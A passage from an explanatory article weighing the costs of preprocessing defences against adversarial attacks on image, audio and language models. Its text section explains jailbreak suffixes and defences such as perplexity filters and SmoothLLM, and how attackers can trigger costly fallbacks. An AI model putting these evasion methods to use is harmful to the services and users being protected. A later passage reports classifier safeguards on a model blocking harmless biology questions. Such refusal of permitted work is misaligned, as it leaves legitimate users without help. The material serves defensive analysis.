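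The accuracies aren't fully comparable either. Kazoom and colleagues attribute them all to a test set of 400 images, where every score must be a multiple of 0.25%. DIFFender's 70.90% is not, and it appears to come from their other test set, APRICOT. It equals 619 correct answers out of 873, the size of APRICOT, and matches DIFFender's score there for the largest patches. On APRICOT, JPEG scored 41.11% and SAC 52.80%, so DIFFender's lead over SAC is about 18 percentage points, not the three in the table.

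The tests used two standard patch attacks, neither designed to survive the defences, so the scores are upper bounds on the protection against an adaptive attacker. The database method's result needs particular caution because its database included patches made with one of these two attacks. An attacker who knew this could try to design a patch unlike any of the stored ones.

### Cleaning only the suspicious inputs

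A service can save time by checking every image quickly and cleaning only those that look suspicious. Suppose the check takes 5 ms and the cleaner 1.08 seconds, and the check sends 1% of honest images to the cleaner. The average is

5 + 0.01 × 1,080 = 15.8 ms

which seems to fit comfortably into a 33 ms budget. But no image actually takes 15.8 ms. Most take 5 ms, and the rest take 1,085.

The slow images also delay the ones behind them. Suppose one processor handles a 30-frame-per-second stream in order and cleans exactly one frame in every 100. While it works on that frame, about 32 more arrive and wait. The processor then needs time to clear the backlog, so 38 of every 100 frames finish late, even without counting the time the model takes.

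An attacker can make this much worse by sending images that set off the check. They don't have to fool the model, so a crude and obvious attack image will do. If a share a of all requests comes from the attacker and the check flags a share q of honest images, the average time is

T = 5 + [a + (1 − a) · q] × 1,080 ms

With q at 1% and a at 5%, T is 69.3 ms. One processor could handle about 63 images per second without the attacker but only 14 with the attacker. In their survey, Gu and colleagues warn of a similar problem in systems that fall back on a safe response when uncertainty is high, because an attacker can trigger the fallback on purpose to deny service to others.

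The operator can limit how often the cleaner runs, but must then decide what to do with suspicious images above the limit. If the service classifies them without cleaning, an attacker can reach the limit with obvious fakes and then send the real attack. If it refuses them, some honest customers get no answer. A separate limit for each account helps, but an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

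Conditional defences are safer when the extra step runs quickly. *Closing the Gap: Achieving Better Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoffs Against Query-Based Attacks* proposes turning on random defences only when the model has low confidence in its answer. Attackers who search by sending many queries have to pass through regions where confidence is low, while confident predictions on ordinary images stay unchanged. The method is meant to preserve clean accuracy rather than to save time. If the extra step is a random resize, an attacker who triggers it on every request adds little delay.

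### Large uploads

The sender also controls the size of the image. A filter that takes 2 ms per megapixel would need about 2.5 ms for an image of 1,120 × 1,120 pixels, 24 ms for the 12-megapixel dog photograph and 200 ms for a 100-megapixel upload. A sender can slow the selective median filter in the same way.

A limit on image dimensions caps this time. With a maximum of 1,120 pixels per side, the filter in the example never takes more than about 2.5 ms. A limit on file size doesn't work as well, because a plain-coloured image of 100 megapixels can compress to less than a megabyte. The service should read the dimensions from the start of the file and reject an oversized image before decoding it.

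Filtering after resizing also keeps the filter's running time constant. The resized image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels however large the upload was, so the filter would take about 0.1 ms. This works for filters aimed at adversarial examples, but repairs against image-scaling attacks have to happen before resizing. The service must still decode and shrink the upload.

Size limits can also protect the model, since some newer models do more work on larger images. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, running on a small local device, took 1.6 seconds to process its input with a 224 × 224 pixel image and 18.7 seconds with an 896 × 896 one, before it began to answer. The time to write the answer depended on its length. For another model, asking for a one-word answer cut the writing time from 18.0 to 0.07 seconds. A service that lets users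 choose the question therefore also needs to limit the length of answers.

### When the attacker wants a slow answer

In a latency attack, the attacker's aim is to make the system do more work. The prediction may stay correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy might not notice. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, attacked a system that divides its work between a small model on a local device and a large one in the cloud. The device answers when the probabilities of its two most likely classes are far enough apart, and otherwise sends the image to the cloud. The small model takes 1.30 ms and the large one 27.4 ms, so the average computing time is

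1.30 + q × 27.4 ms

where q is the share of images sent to the cloud. For ordinary images q is about 46%, which gives 13.9 ms. By changing colour values by up to 8/255, the attacker brought the two probabilities closer together and raised q to 99.9%. The average roughly doubled, to 28.7 ms.

Waiting times grew much more than computing times. In a simulation with 50 requests per second, ordinary traffic sent about 23 per second to the cloud model, which can handle about 36.5. When half the requests came from attackers, the load reached the model's full capacity. The 99th-percentile latency (p99) for benign requests sent to the cloud rose from about 165 ms to 1,738 ms. These figures exclude network delays and depend on how requests arrive. With other arrival patterns, the p99 rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8.

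Gu and colleagues then tried 12 preprocessing settings on the device, covering JPEG compression, coarser colours, random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and coarser colours combined with a median filter. Attackers who didn't know about the preprocessing still caused the device to send between 85.6% and about 93% of images to the cloud. Adaptive attackers, who used BPDA or averaged over random draws, raised this to at least 99.8% with every setting.

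The defences also lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 percentage points. The model was less confident on processed images, so the share of clean images sent to the cloud rose by up to 7.5 percentage points. Sending that many more images adds about 2.1 ms of computing time to the average request, even if the filter itself takes no time. A filter that took 3 ms on the device would take more than twice as long as the small model.

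This extra cloud traffic would also make the system easier to overload. In the simulated system, the cloud reaches its capacity when attackers send about 50% of requests. If preprocessing sends another 7.5% of honest requests to the cloud and has no effect on the attack, that threshold falls to about 42%.

Preprocessing does not help against an attacker who can submit any picture. About 46% of the ordinary test images already went to the cloud, so the attacker could collect and send such images, which contain no manipulation for a filter to remove.

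Gu and colleagues propose limiting how much cloud work each user can request, rather than cleaning images. Their system gives priority to logged-in users and can also cap the total from everyone else. In a simulated flood of requests from many fake identities, the full version reduced 99th-percentile latency for benign cloud requests from 1,738 ms to 85 ms. But it refused 52.1% of the cloud requests from legitimate users who weren't logged in and gave them the small model's answer instead. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for all benign requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

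### When preprocessing saves time

Preprocessing has worked better against an attack on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then removes duplicates by comparing them in a step called non-maximum suppression. In common versions, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) introduced an attack that exploits this growth by adding many false candidate boxes while keeping the original detections.

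Such an attack can break a 33 ms budget. The survey cites one called Groundswell, which raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time per image from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. At that setting the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before, so the attack would be easy to notice. A gentler setting preserved 64% of the detections, but the total time was only 24.0 ms, which is within the budget.

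The survey reports that adaptive resizing cut the time for non-maximum suppression by 90.18% on an attacked YOLOv5-large detector. The gain for the whole system depends on suppression's share of the total time. If suppression took 20 of 40 ms, the total would fall to about 22 ms plus the time for the extra resize, so the defence would save time overall if the resize took less than about 18 ms.

In tests of four attacks on detectors, JPEG compression and a diffusion purifier also brought the number of boxes left after suppression close to normal, with some exceptions for JPEG. The tests did not measure time or include attackers who adapted to the preprocessing. The survey describes no test of adaptive resizing against such attackers either.

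A resize that shrinks the image should keep some of its benefit even against an adaptive attack. YOLOv5 proposes a fixed number of boxes for each small area of the image, up to about 25,000 in total at its usual input size. Halving the width and height cuts that maximum to about a quarter, whatever pattern the attacker adds. But it also shrinks a distant pedestrian from 20 pixels tall to 10, and the detector might miss them.

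## Do the same costs appear with sound and text?

Sound is similar enough to images that most of the same defences work on it. A recording is a row of numbers, usually 16,000 per second in speech systems and often whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A defender can smooth, round or rebuild these numbers much as they would pixels. Text has no such scale, since no word lies halfway between "with" and "without", so a defence has to reword a message, scramble some of it or block it.

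### Rounding and filtering a recording

Downsampling audio from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second removes every frequency above 4,000 Hz, along with any part of an attack in that range. It also removes much of the difference between "s" and "f", which is one reason people spell out names on the telephone. A filter can remove other frequencies, such as those of a hum below the pitch of speech.

Quantisation rounds each audio sample to the nearest permitted value. With 8 bits per sample instead of 16, these values lie 256 of the original levels apart. An attacker's change of 30 levels then disappears about 88% of the time and grows to 256 levels the other 12%. Quiet speech loses the most, because a passage whose samples all stay within 100 levels of zero becomes silence.

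*De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of voice cloning, describes filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective. It says the best results on spoken commands come from diffusion purifiers, which add noise to a recording and then remove it.

### Adding noise to a voice

Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Testers usually measure a system's accuracy by its equal error rate. They set the threshold so that the system rejects genuine speakers at the same rate as it accepts impostors, and report that rate.

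*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 4,000 pairs of recordings from YouTube. The attacker could change each sample by up to 30 levels and took 50 gradient steps. The last column of the table gives the real-time factor, which is the processing time, including the verifier's, divided by the length of the recording.

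| Preprocessing | Error, clean recordings | Error, attacker unaware | Error, attacker aware | Real-time factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 0.006 |
| AudioPure, a diffusion purifier | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 0.050 |
| Noise predictor, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 0.014 |
| Noise predictor, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 0.014 |

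Random noise more than doubles the error rate on clean recordings. Among the 2,000 pairs of recordings from the same person, wrongful rejections rise from 25 to 59. With the one-step noise predictor, they rise only to 35, and an increase of ten could be due to chance.

The predictor is a small network that chooses noise to suit each recording. It blends its choice with ordinary random noise:

noise = λ · prediction + √(1 − λ²) · random noise, with λ = 0.7

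The system then turns the recording down slightly and adds the blend. In training, the network learns to choose noise that leaves the speaker recognisable to a fixed verifier, whether or not the recording contains an attack. The system saves time by not removing the noise afterwards.

Bai and colleagues skipped the denoiser because it seemed to contribute little. Removing it from AudioPure raised the error rate against an unaware attacker only from 3.85% to 4.05% and cut processing time by 91%. They concluded that the noise provides most of the robustness.

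The results for aware attackers fit this conclusion less well. AudioPure and plain random noise leave recordings almost equally noisy, yet the attacker raises the error rate to only 10.40% against AudioPure, compared with 41.60% against plain noise. The denoiser may provide real protection, or it may just spoil the attacker's gradients, as happened with image purifiers. Designing an attack against plain noise and then trying it on AudioPure would help settle this. The attack also ran for only fifty steps, so a longer one might raise all these error rates.

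Choosing the noise with a network does not guarantee robustness either. Another version of the predictor, which adds its noise at full strength without turning the recording down, had an error rate of 53.30% against an aware attacker, slightly worse than guessing.

All the defences in the table are fast enough for a live call. For a ten-second recording, the total time is 0.06 seconds with random noise, 0.14 with the predictor and 0.5 with AudioPure. A variant of AudioPure that sets the amount of noise separately for each recording would take almost 11 seconds, longer than the recording.

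### What happens to the words?

Bai and colleagues also transcribed the processed recordings with Whisper, a speech recogniser. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. They measured fidelity with a signal-to-distortion ratio, which, like PSNR, is expressed in decibels.

| Preprocessing | Fidelity, clean audiobooks | Word errors, clean audiobooks | Word errors, attacked YouTube speech |
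| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3.88% | 4.69% |
| Random noise | 14.9 dB | 3.20% | 8.49% |
| AudioPure | 14.9 dB | 3.20% | 8.64% |
| SpeechTokenizer, a learned codec | 1.4 dB | 3.10% | 10.06% |
| Noise predictor, one step | 15.2 dB | 3.14% | 6.15% |
| Noise predictor and matching denoiser | 23.3 dB | 4.83% | 5.80% |

The last column shows how much the processing harms word recognition, not how well speech recognition resists attack, because the attacks targeted the speaker verifier. Random noise nearly doubled the word errors on YouTube speech but did not increase them on audiobooks, which have little background noise. The small improvement on audiobooks is hard to explain and might not appear with another recogniser.

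Fidelity is an even worse guide to accuracy for speech than PSNR is for images. SpeechTokenizer compresses speech into a short code and rebuilds it, and the measured distortion was nearly as strong as the speech itself. Yet it had the fewest word errors on audiobooks, while the system with the highest fidelity had the most. A codec can shift the phase of a sound wave, which lowers measured fidelity but is hardly noticeable to listeners.

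Purification has the same drawback when an attacker uses it. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) tests small changes that people can make to their recordings to stay anonymous. Most purifiers tested weakened this protection but also distorted the speech, which made the speaker harder to identify.

Sound detectors, like image detectors, catch more attacks when they are set to reject more clean inputs. *SpeechGuard* (2026) screens recordings for backdoor triggers. In one difficult case, where the trigger was environmental noise, a threshold that rejected 1% of clean recordings let through 16.10% of the attacked ones. Rejecting 5% of clean recordings reduced this to 6.50%.

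### Scoring and rewording a prompt

Early work on text defences concentrated on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it was trained to refuse. One attack from 2023 adds a string that looks like gibberish and is about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads as a unit). *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) tested three simple defences against this attack.

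The first was a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text. For a prompt of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a customer writes 90 such tokens and pastes in a ten-token product code whose tokens each have a probability of 1/10,000. The perplexity of the whole message is only about 37, but that of a ten-token window around the code is 10,000. Checking in windows therefore catches short strings of gibberish more reliably, but also flags more honest messages.

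The filter caught nearly every attack that didn't take it into account. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions when it scored the whole prompt and 8.9% when it scored the prompt in windows. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on the scoring model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls the false-positive rate of such filters low. Jain and colleagues consider blocking about one in ten legitimate requests untenable, and their measurements are better evidence than the survey's description. *MemPoison* (2026) found that strict perplexity limits made AI agents that store text in memory noticeably less useful.

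The second defence uses another language model to paraphrase the prompt. This reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna, a chatbot model, from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. But the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 10% for two models and 15% for a third. The paraphrasing model sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Jain and colleagues also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which would be too short for a prompt that includes a contract or a page of code.

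The third defence, retokenisation, keeps every letter but splits the text into smaller tokens, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Many tokenisers build words by merging short pieces, and this defence skips a random share of the merges. Skipping 40% lowered the models' win rate against a reference model on the AlpacaEval test by 4.3 to 6.8 percentage points. Processing the extra tokens also takes more computation. The models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests that contained no attack string.

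### Voting over misspelt copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey et al., 2023) adapts voting over noisy copies to text. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. It then checks which answers look like successful jailbreaks, takes a majority vote, and returns one answer that agrees with the majority.

If each copy independently has a probability α of disabling the attack, the defence succeeds with probability

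Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, two copies stop the attack 96% of the time and ten copies 99.4%, because a tie counts as a failed attack. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first extra copy. In the experiments, two copies with 10% of characters replaced cut the attack's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

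This calculation, unlike the certificate for smoothed image classifiers, depends on how fragile the attack is. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails whenever at least a certain number of its characters change. Their adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one, but many image defences passed their developers' own adaptive tests and later failed.

The table compares how much the four defences reduce ordinary performance. All the results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and the performance tests differ.

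| Defence | Extra work per prompt | Loss on ordinary tasks | Honest prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | Scoring the prompt | None if the prompt passes | 6.3–8.9% |
| Paraphrasing | One more model call | About 10–15% | None by design |
| Retokenisation | More tokens, no extra call | 4.3–6.8 points | None by design |
| SmoothLLM, 20 copies, q = 5% | 19 more model calls | 5.5–6.4 points | None by design |

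A perplexity filter can add almost no computation, because a language model already computes the probabilities the filter needs as it reads the prompt. SmoothLLM with 20 copies of the prompt takes 20 times as much computation to answer, though running the copies in parallel would limit the delay.

Extra copies of a prompt don't make SmoothLLM's answers more accurate, because it votes only on whether the answers are jailbreaks and then returns the answer to one misspelt copy. A smoothed image classifier votes on the label itself, so occasional errors are outvoted. If 5% of characters change, a four-digit number in the prompt stays intact about 81% of the time, so nearly one answer in five could rest on a wrong price or date.

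Robey and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this loss. If the vote results in no jailbreak being found, the system answers the original prompt, which takes one more call. On an instruction-following test, this version matched the undefended model at every level of misspelling.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) judges that changing characters gives an unfavourable trade-off, and instead uses changes meant to preserve meaning. But it is hard to verify that a change has preserved meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol" changes three letters and reverses the advice, while a faithful paraphrase may change almost every word, so counting altered characters would rate the dangerous version as closer to the original. A designer therefore has to test whether the answers remain correct, and an average over general questions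 may hide errors in doses, dates and negations.

### When the cost is a refusal

Classifiers that screen requests typically have the same drawback as image detectors, in that they wrongly block some honest users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses such classifiers to block help with weapons, among other things. These classifiers check the model's answers as well as the prompts, so they are only partly preprocessing.

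Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead of two versions of the classifiers. The first, from 2025, increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The second added about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. These are the developer's own figures, and the two versions ran on different models.

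*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains how the cost fell. The developers first built a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together, which cost 50% more than the earlier system. They then put a model about a third of its size in front to screen all traffic and pass on roughly 10%. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the pair costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

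This, together with a newer large classifier and faster software, cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer classifier alone accounted for a factor of three. An attacker who got every conversation passed on to the second stage would raise the pair's compute from 0.43 to 1.33 units. The increase could be much larger if the second stage were a slow image purifier.

The final version replaces the small screening model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

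The average refusal rate can be low even when refusals are common in one field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. A chemist could therefore meet far more refusals than the overall increase of 0.38 percentage points suggests. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but cost more to run.

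Refusals can also rise again when a developer considers a new model more dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" set off the safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and some of the triggers were correct. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut biology interventions by about 85%. In September, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

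Fable 5 sends many blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and the weaker model passed 17.6% of those diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks. If those tasks were no harder than the others, diverting them lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 percentage points, whereas refusing them would have lowered it by about 3.5.

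## How can a designer decide whether a defence is worth its cost?

A defence pays for itself if the attacks it stops would have done more harm than the honest errors and delays it causes. Suppose a share p of all inputs are attacks. The defence is worth having when

p × ΔA × Hₐ > (1 − p) × ΔE × Hₑ + T

Here ΔA is the fall in the attack success rate, and Hₐ is the average harm from a successful attack. ΔE is the rise in the error rate on honest inputs, Hₑ is the average harm from one of those errors, and T is the cost of the extra processing time per input. Hₐ, Hₑ and T need a common unit, such as dollars.

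Suppose, for illustration, that a defence lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point and cuts attack success from 90% to 10%. Suppose also that each error on a clean input counts as a loss of 1, each successful attack counts as a loss of 1,000, and the extra time is ignored. The defence then breaks even when about one input in 80,000 is an attack, and is worthwhile above that rate. At the break-even rate, a million inputs contain 12.5 attacks. The defence stops ten of them, which avoids a loss of 10,000, but it also causes about 10,000 extra errors on clean inputs, which add an equal loss.

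Now suppose an adaptive attacker limits the drop in attack success to five points, from 90% to 85%. There must then be 200 attacks per million inputs for the defence to stop the same ten, so it is worthwhile only if at least about one input in 5,000 is an attack.

When time is free, the rule becomes

p / (1 − p) > (ΔE / ΔA) × (Hₑ / Hₐ)

The ratio of harms therefore matters as much as any laboratory measurement. In the 2018 filter tests, lowering JPEG quality from 50 to 20 raised overall accuracy only if more than 83% of inputs were attacks, but that calculation counted every error equally. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an error on an honest input, the same change is worthwhile once about one input in 210 is an attack. Even this overstates the case for JPEG, because the attackers in those tests didn't know about the compression. A defence that gives no protection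 can't be justified however common attacks are, and four of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested made an already robust model weaker.

Computing costs often change the answer less than one might expect. At an illustrative $2 per hour for a graphics card, DiffPure's 4.13 seconds per image cost about 0.23 cents. If an error on an honest input costs $1, losing one percentage point of clean accuracy costs an average of 1 cent per honest input. Adding DiffPure's running time to the first example moves the break-even point from one attack in 80,000 inputs to about one in 65,000. Lee and Kim's purifier takes 46.98 seconds, which would move the break-even point to about one in 22,000.

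The cost of a missed deadline is harder to estimate. If a camera system needs an answer within 33 ms, a defence that makes it miss that deadline is useless even if it costs little, so the designer should rule it out before doing this calculation. If a service cleans only suspicious inputs, T depends on p, because attackers can trigger the cleaning on purpose.

### How many inputs are attacks?

Operators rarely know p, and they can't work it out from a count of known attacks alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool identity checks used by US state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020. Calculating the share of checks that were attacks would also require the number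 of honest checks.

One commercial detector of phishing pages passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases, or 2.2%. The sample excludes every page that the detector classified with confidence, including any attack it confidently classified as benign, so the share in all traffic could be higher or lower.

These attackers also used much simpler methods than those in most robustness tests. Those who targeted ID.me wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of other people, and the phishers cropped, masked or blurred their images. In 2022, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get past ID.me in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. A filter that removes changes of 8/255 per colour value would probably not stop an attacker wearing a wig. The designer has to estimate ΔA for the attacks the service is likely to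 face, which may not be the ones in the published tests.

Finding no attacks is weak evidence too. If an operator inspects 10,000 random uploads and finds none, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, well above both break-even points in the illustration. Showing that p is below one in 80,000 would take about 240,000 clean inspections, and the inspectors would have to recognise every attack they saw.

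A designer will often find it easier to work out the break-even share, meaning the share of uploads that would have to be attacks for the defence to be worthwhile, and then judge whether the true share is likely to exceed it. If the break-even share is one in 80,000, a service with a million uploads a day would break even at 12.5 attacks a day. A bank may be sure it gets more than that, while the developer of an app that identifies garden plants may be sure it doesn't.

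### What happens when attackers respond?

A defence prevents less harm if attackers can retry many times and the harm happens only once per attacker, as when someone needs a single fraudulent account. If a defence cuts the success rate of each attempt from 90% to 10%, it lowers the chance of success on a single attempt by 80 percentage points. But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 65% of the time with the defence and almost always without it, so the reduction is only about 35 points.

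If a defence makes some attackers give up or move to another target, it is worth more than the rule suggests. The designer can allow for this by comparing total expected harm with and without the defence, using a different p for each. But the p with the defence is a guess about how attackers will respond to it.

Attackers can also develop their attacks on a defended practice model. When Fenaux and colleagues attacked defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack developed on an undefended practice model raised the error rate by 4.61 points. The best attack developed on a defended one raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much.

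This changes the decision less than the ratio suggests. One of their attacks caused an 85.55% error rate on undefended CIFAR-10 models. On defended models, it caused a 15.68% error rate when the practice model was undefended and 29.47% when it was defended. These rates are about 70 and 56 points lower than on the undefended models. However, the defended models' error rate on clean inputs was 6.3 points higher. If all errors do equal harm, the defence reduces total harm only if attacks make up more than 8.3% of inputs when the practice model is undefended, or 10.1% when it is defended. The comparison is rough because the defended and undefended models differ in design.

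Fenaux and colleagues also modelled the choice of whether to defend as a game in which each side tries to anticipate the other. Against the same attack on ImageNet, the defender did best by secretly using an undefended model 21.53% of the time, because an attacker who prepares for a defended target does slightly less damage to an undefended one. Announcing a fixed choice raised the error rate under attack from 36.07% to 36.41%. By these figures, a company gains very little by hiding whether it has a defence. But the game includes only accuracy under attack, so it can't show whether the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is acceptable.

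### Can an average hide a disaster?

The rule treats one loss of $1 million as equal to a million losses of $1. A company might absorb the small losses easily and go bankrupt from the large one. For disasters, it makes more sense to limit the chance that one happens at all. If a system faces N independent attacks a year and each succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^N

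If each attack independently succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks in a year succeeds is above 99.99% when s is 10% and 63% when s is 1%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires s to be about 0.01%. None of the filters or purifiers in the preceding sections has come close to that rate against adaptive attackers. The designer must therefore limit what a successful attack can do, for example by requiring confirmation of sensitive actions, or block some attacks with upload limits and previews.

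Averages can also hide harm to honest users. A one-point loss in clean accuracy could be a ten-point loss for the tenth of users whose documents have small print, and no loss for everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimising a system for robustness can make its results less accurate and less fair. Calculating ΔE and Hₑ separately for important groups would show which groups the errors affect.

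### How can a designer compare several defences?

With several candidates, the designer can first discard any that another matches or beats on speed, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. The rest form the Pareto front, where switching from one candidate to another improves at least one measure but worsens at least one other. If only these three measures matter, the designer can do this without estimating p or the harms.

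*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives figures for a worked example. It tests defences on MNIST's handwritten digits, using a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each. Some defences train the network on attacked images. Others, called purifiers, compare each received image with 100 stored training images, using five versions of the network drawn from the distribution.

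For each pair of a stored image and a version, the purifier estimates how likely an attacker would be to turn that image into the received one. It then averages the network's predictions for the stored images, giving more weight to the likelier images. An updating variant also gives more weight to the versions that best explain the received image.

The table shows six of the nine systems. The mixed attack splits its 50 steps between causing errors and making the network uncertain.

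| System | Clean accuracy | 50-step attack | Mixed attack | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 53% | 1.60 ms |
| Training on one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 60% | about 1.60 ms |
| Training on one-step attacks with noise | 96% | 67% | 84% | about 1.60 ms |
| Training on several kinds of attack | 97% | 70% | 87% | about 1.60 ms |
| Purifier | 87% | 77% | 85% | not reported |
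| Updating purifier | 89% | 81% | 84% | 2,470 ms |

Training on several kinds of attack does at least as well as the first three systems on every measure, so the designer can discard those three. Its one-point lead in clean accuracy over the undefended network is within the variation between test sets, but the conclusion holds even if the two are tied.

Whether the purifiers are worth considering depends on the attack used to test them. The network trained on several kinds of attack has higher clean accuracy than both purifiers and is far faster than the updating one. It is also slightly more robust under the mixed attack, but both purifiers are more robust under the 50-step attack. Real attackers can pick whichever attack works best, so the fair comparison uses each system's lower robust accuracy. This is 70% for the trained network and 81% for the updating purifier, so neither is better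 on every measure.

Replacing the trained network with the updating purifier lowers clean accuracy by eight points and raises accuracy under attack by 11. If all errors do equal harm and running time is ignored, the decision rule makes the swap worthwhile only when more than 42% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an error on a clean input, the swap is worthwhile once about one input in 1,375 is an attack. The purifier's advantage may not hold under stronger attacks, which have greatly reduced the measured robustness of other purifiers.

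Each measure the designer adds makes it harder to discard any option. If training time counts, for example, the undefended network returns to the list because it is the fastest to train. The designer should also account for measurement error. A half-point lead in clean accuracy would not make one purifier clearly better than another with as few test pages as in the shopping-agent experiments.

### Is it cheaper to pay during training?

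Arce and colleagues found that, on an A100 graphics card, training on several kinds of attack increased training time from 2.48 to 4.69 ms per batch of images but added no computation at prediction. The updating purifier left training unchanged but raised prediction time from 1.60 to 2,470 ms per image, a factor of more than 1,500.

The number of predictions determines which defence adds less processing time. An extra 2.21 ms per batch adds 221 seconds to a training run of 100,000 batches. The updating purifier adds that much time over its first 90 images, and for a service that handles a million images it would add about 29 days of processing on one such card.

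This gap is unusually large. The purifier recalculates its comparisons for every input and has to keep training data in memory. The slowdown is smaller on small inputs. On three tabular datasets, such as measurements of wine, the purifier took about five times as long as the undefended model. Some image purifiers are much faster, such as one-step ADBM, which takes 0.06 seconds per image.

The training times are also unusually low because these attacks take a single gradient step. One step needs roughly one extra pass through the network, which fits the near doubling of training time. An attack with ten steps would need about ten extra passes, so training would take roughly 11 times as long. Stronger attacks in training generally produce more robust models, so the poor robust accuracy (14%) from training on plain one-step attacks is weak evidence of how well adversarial training with many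 steps would work.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy as well, according to Vassilev and colleagues. But Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues found no such loss in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026). Their classifier helps align crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam in CERN's Large Hadron Collider. After they continued its training on attacked signals, robust accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2% at the expected noise level and from 39.2% to 57.8% at twice that level. Clean accuracy went from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one signal in a test set of 296.

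Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacked signals helped by adding to a small training set. If so, the benefit might disappear with a larger one. Under the decision rule, a defence that doesn't lower performance on clean inputs or add computation at run time is worth using however small the share of attacked inputs, once the losses it prevents cover the expense of training.

Defences in training may even be necessary before defences at inference achieve much. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction telling vision-language models to ignore text inside images. Attackers changed each colour value by up to 16/255 to make the models repeat an insult written in the picture. The researchers measured how improbable the attacker's sentence was according to the probabilities the models assigned, with a higher score meaning a harder attack.

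For a model with extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the score after 300 attack steps from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference for a moderately robust model, and it seemed to make the attack easier for a model without adversarial training. These figures come from only two runs per setting. Purification, unlike the instruction, can weaken adversarially trained models, as DiffPure did with two classifiers. The designer therefore has to test the combination rather than add up the benefits of its parts.

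The developer also has to repeat adversarial training for each new model, and can't do it for a model that another company owns.

### Why test the system as deployed?

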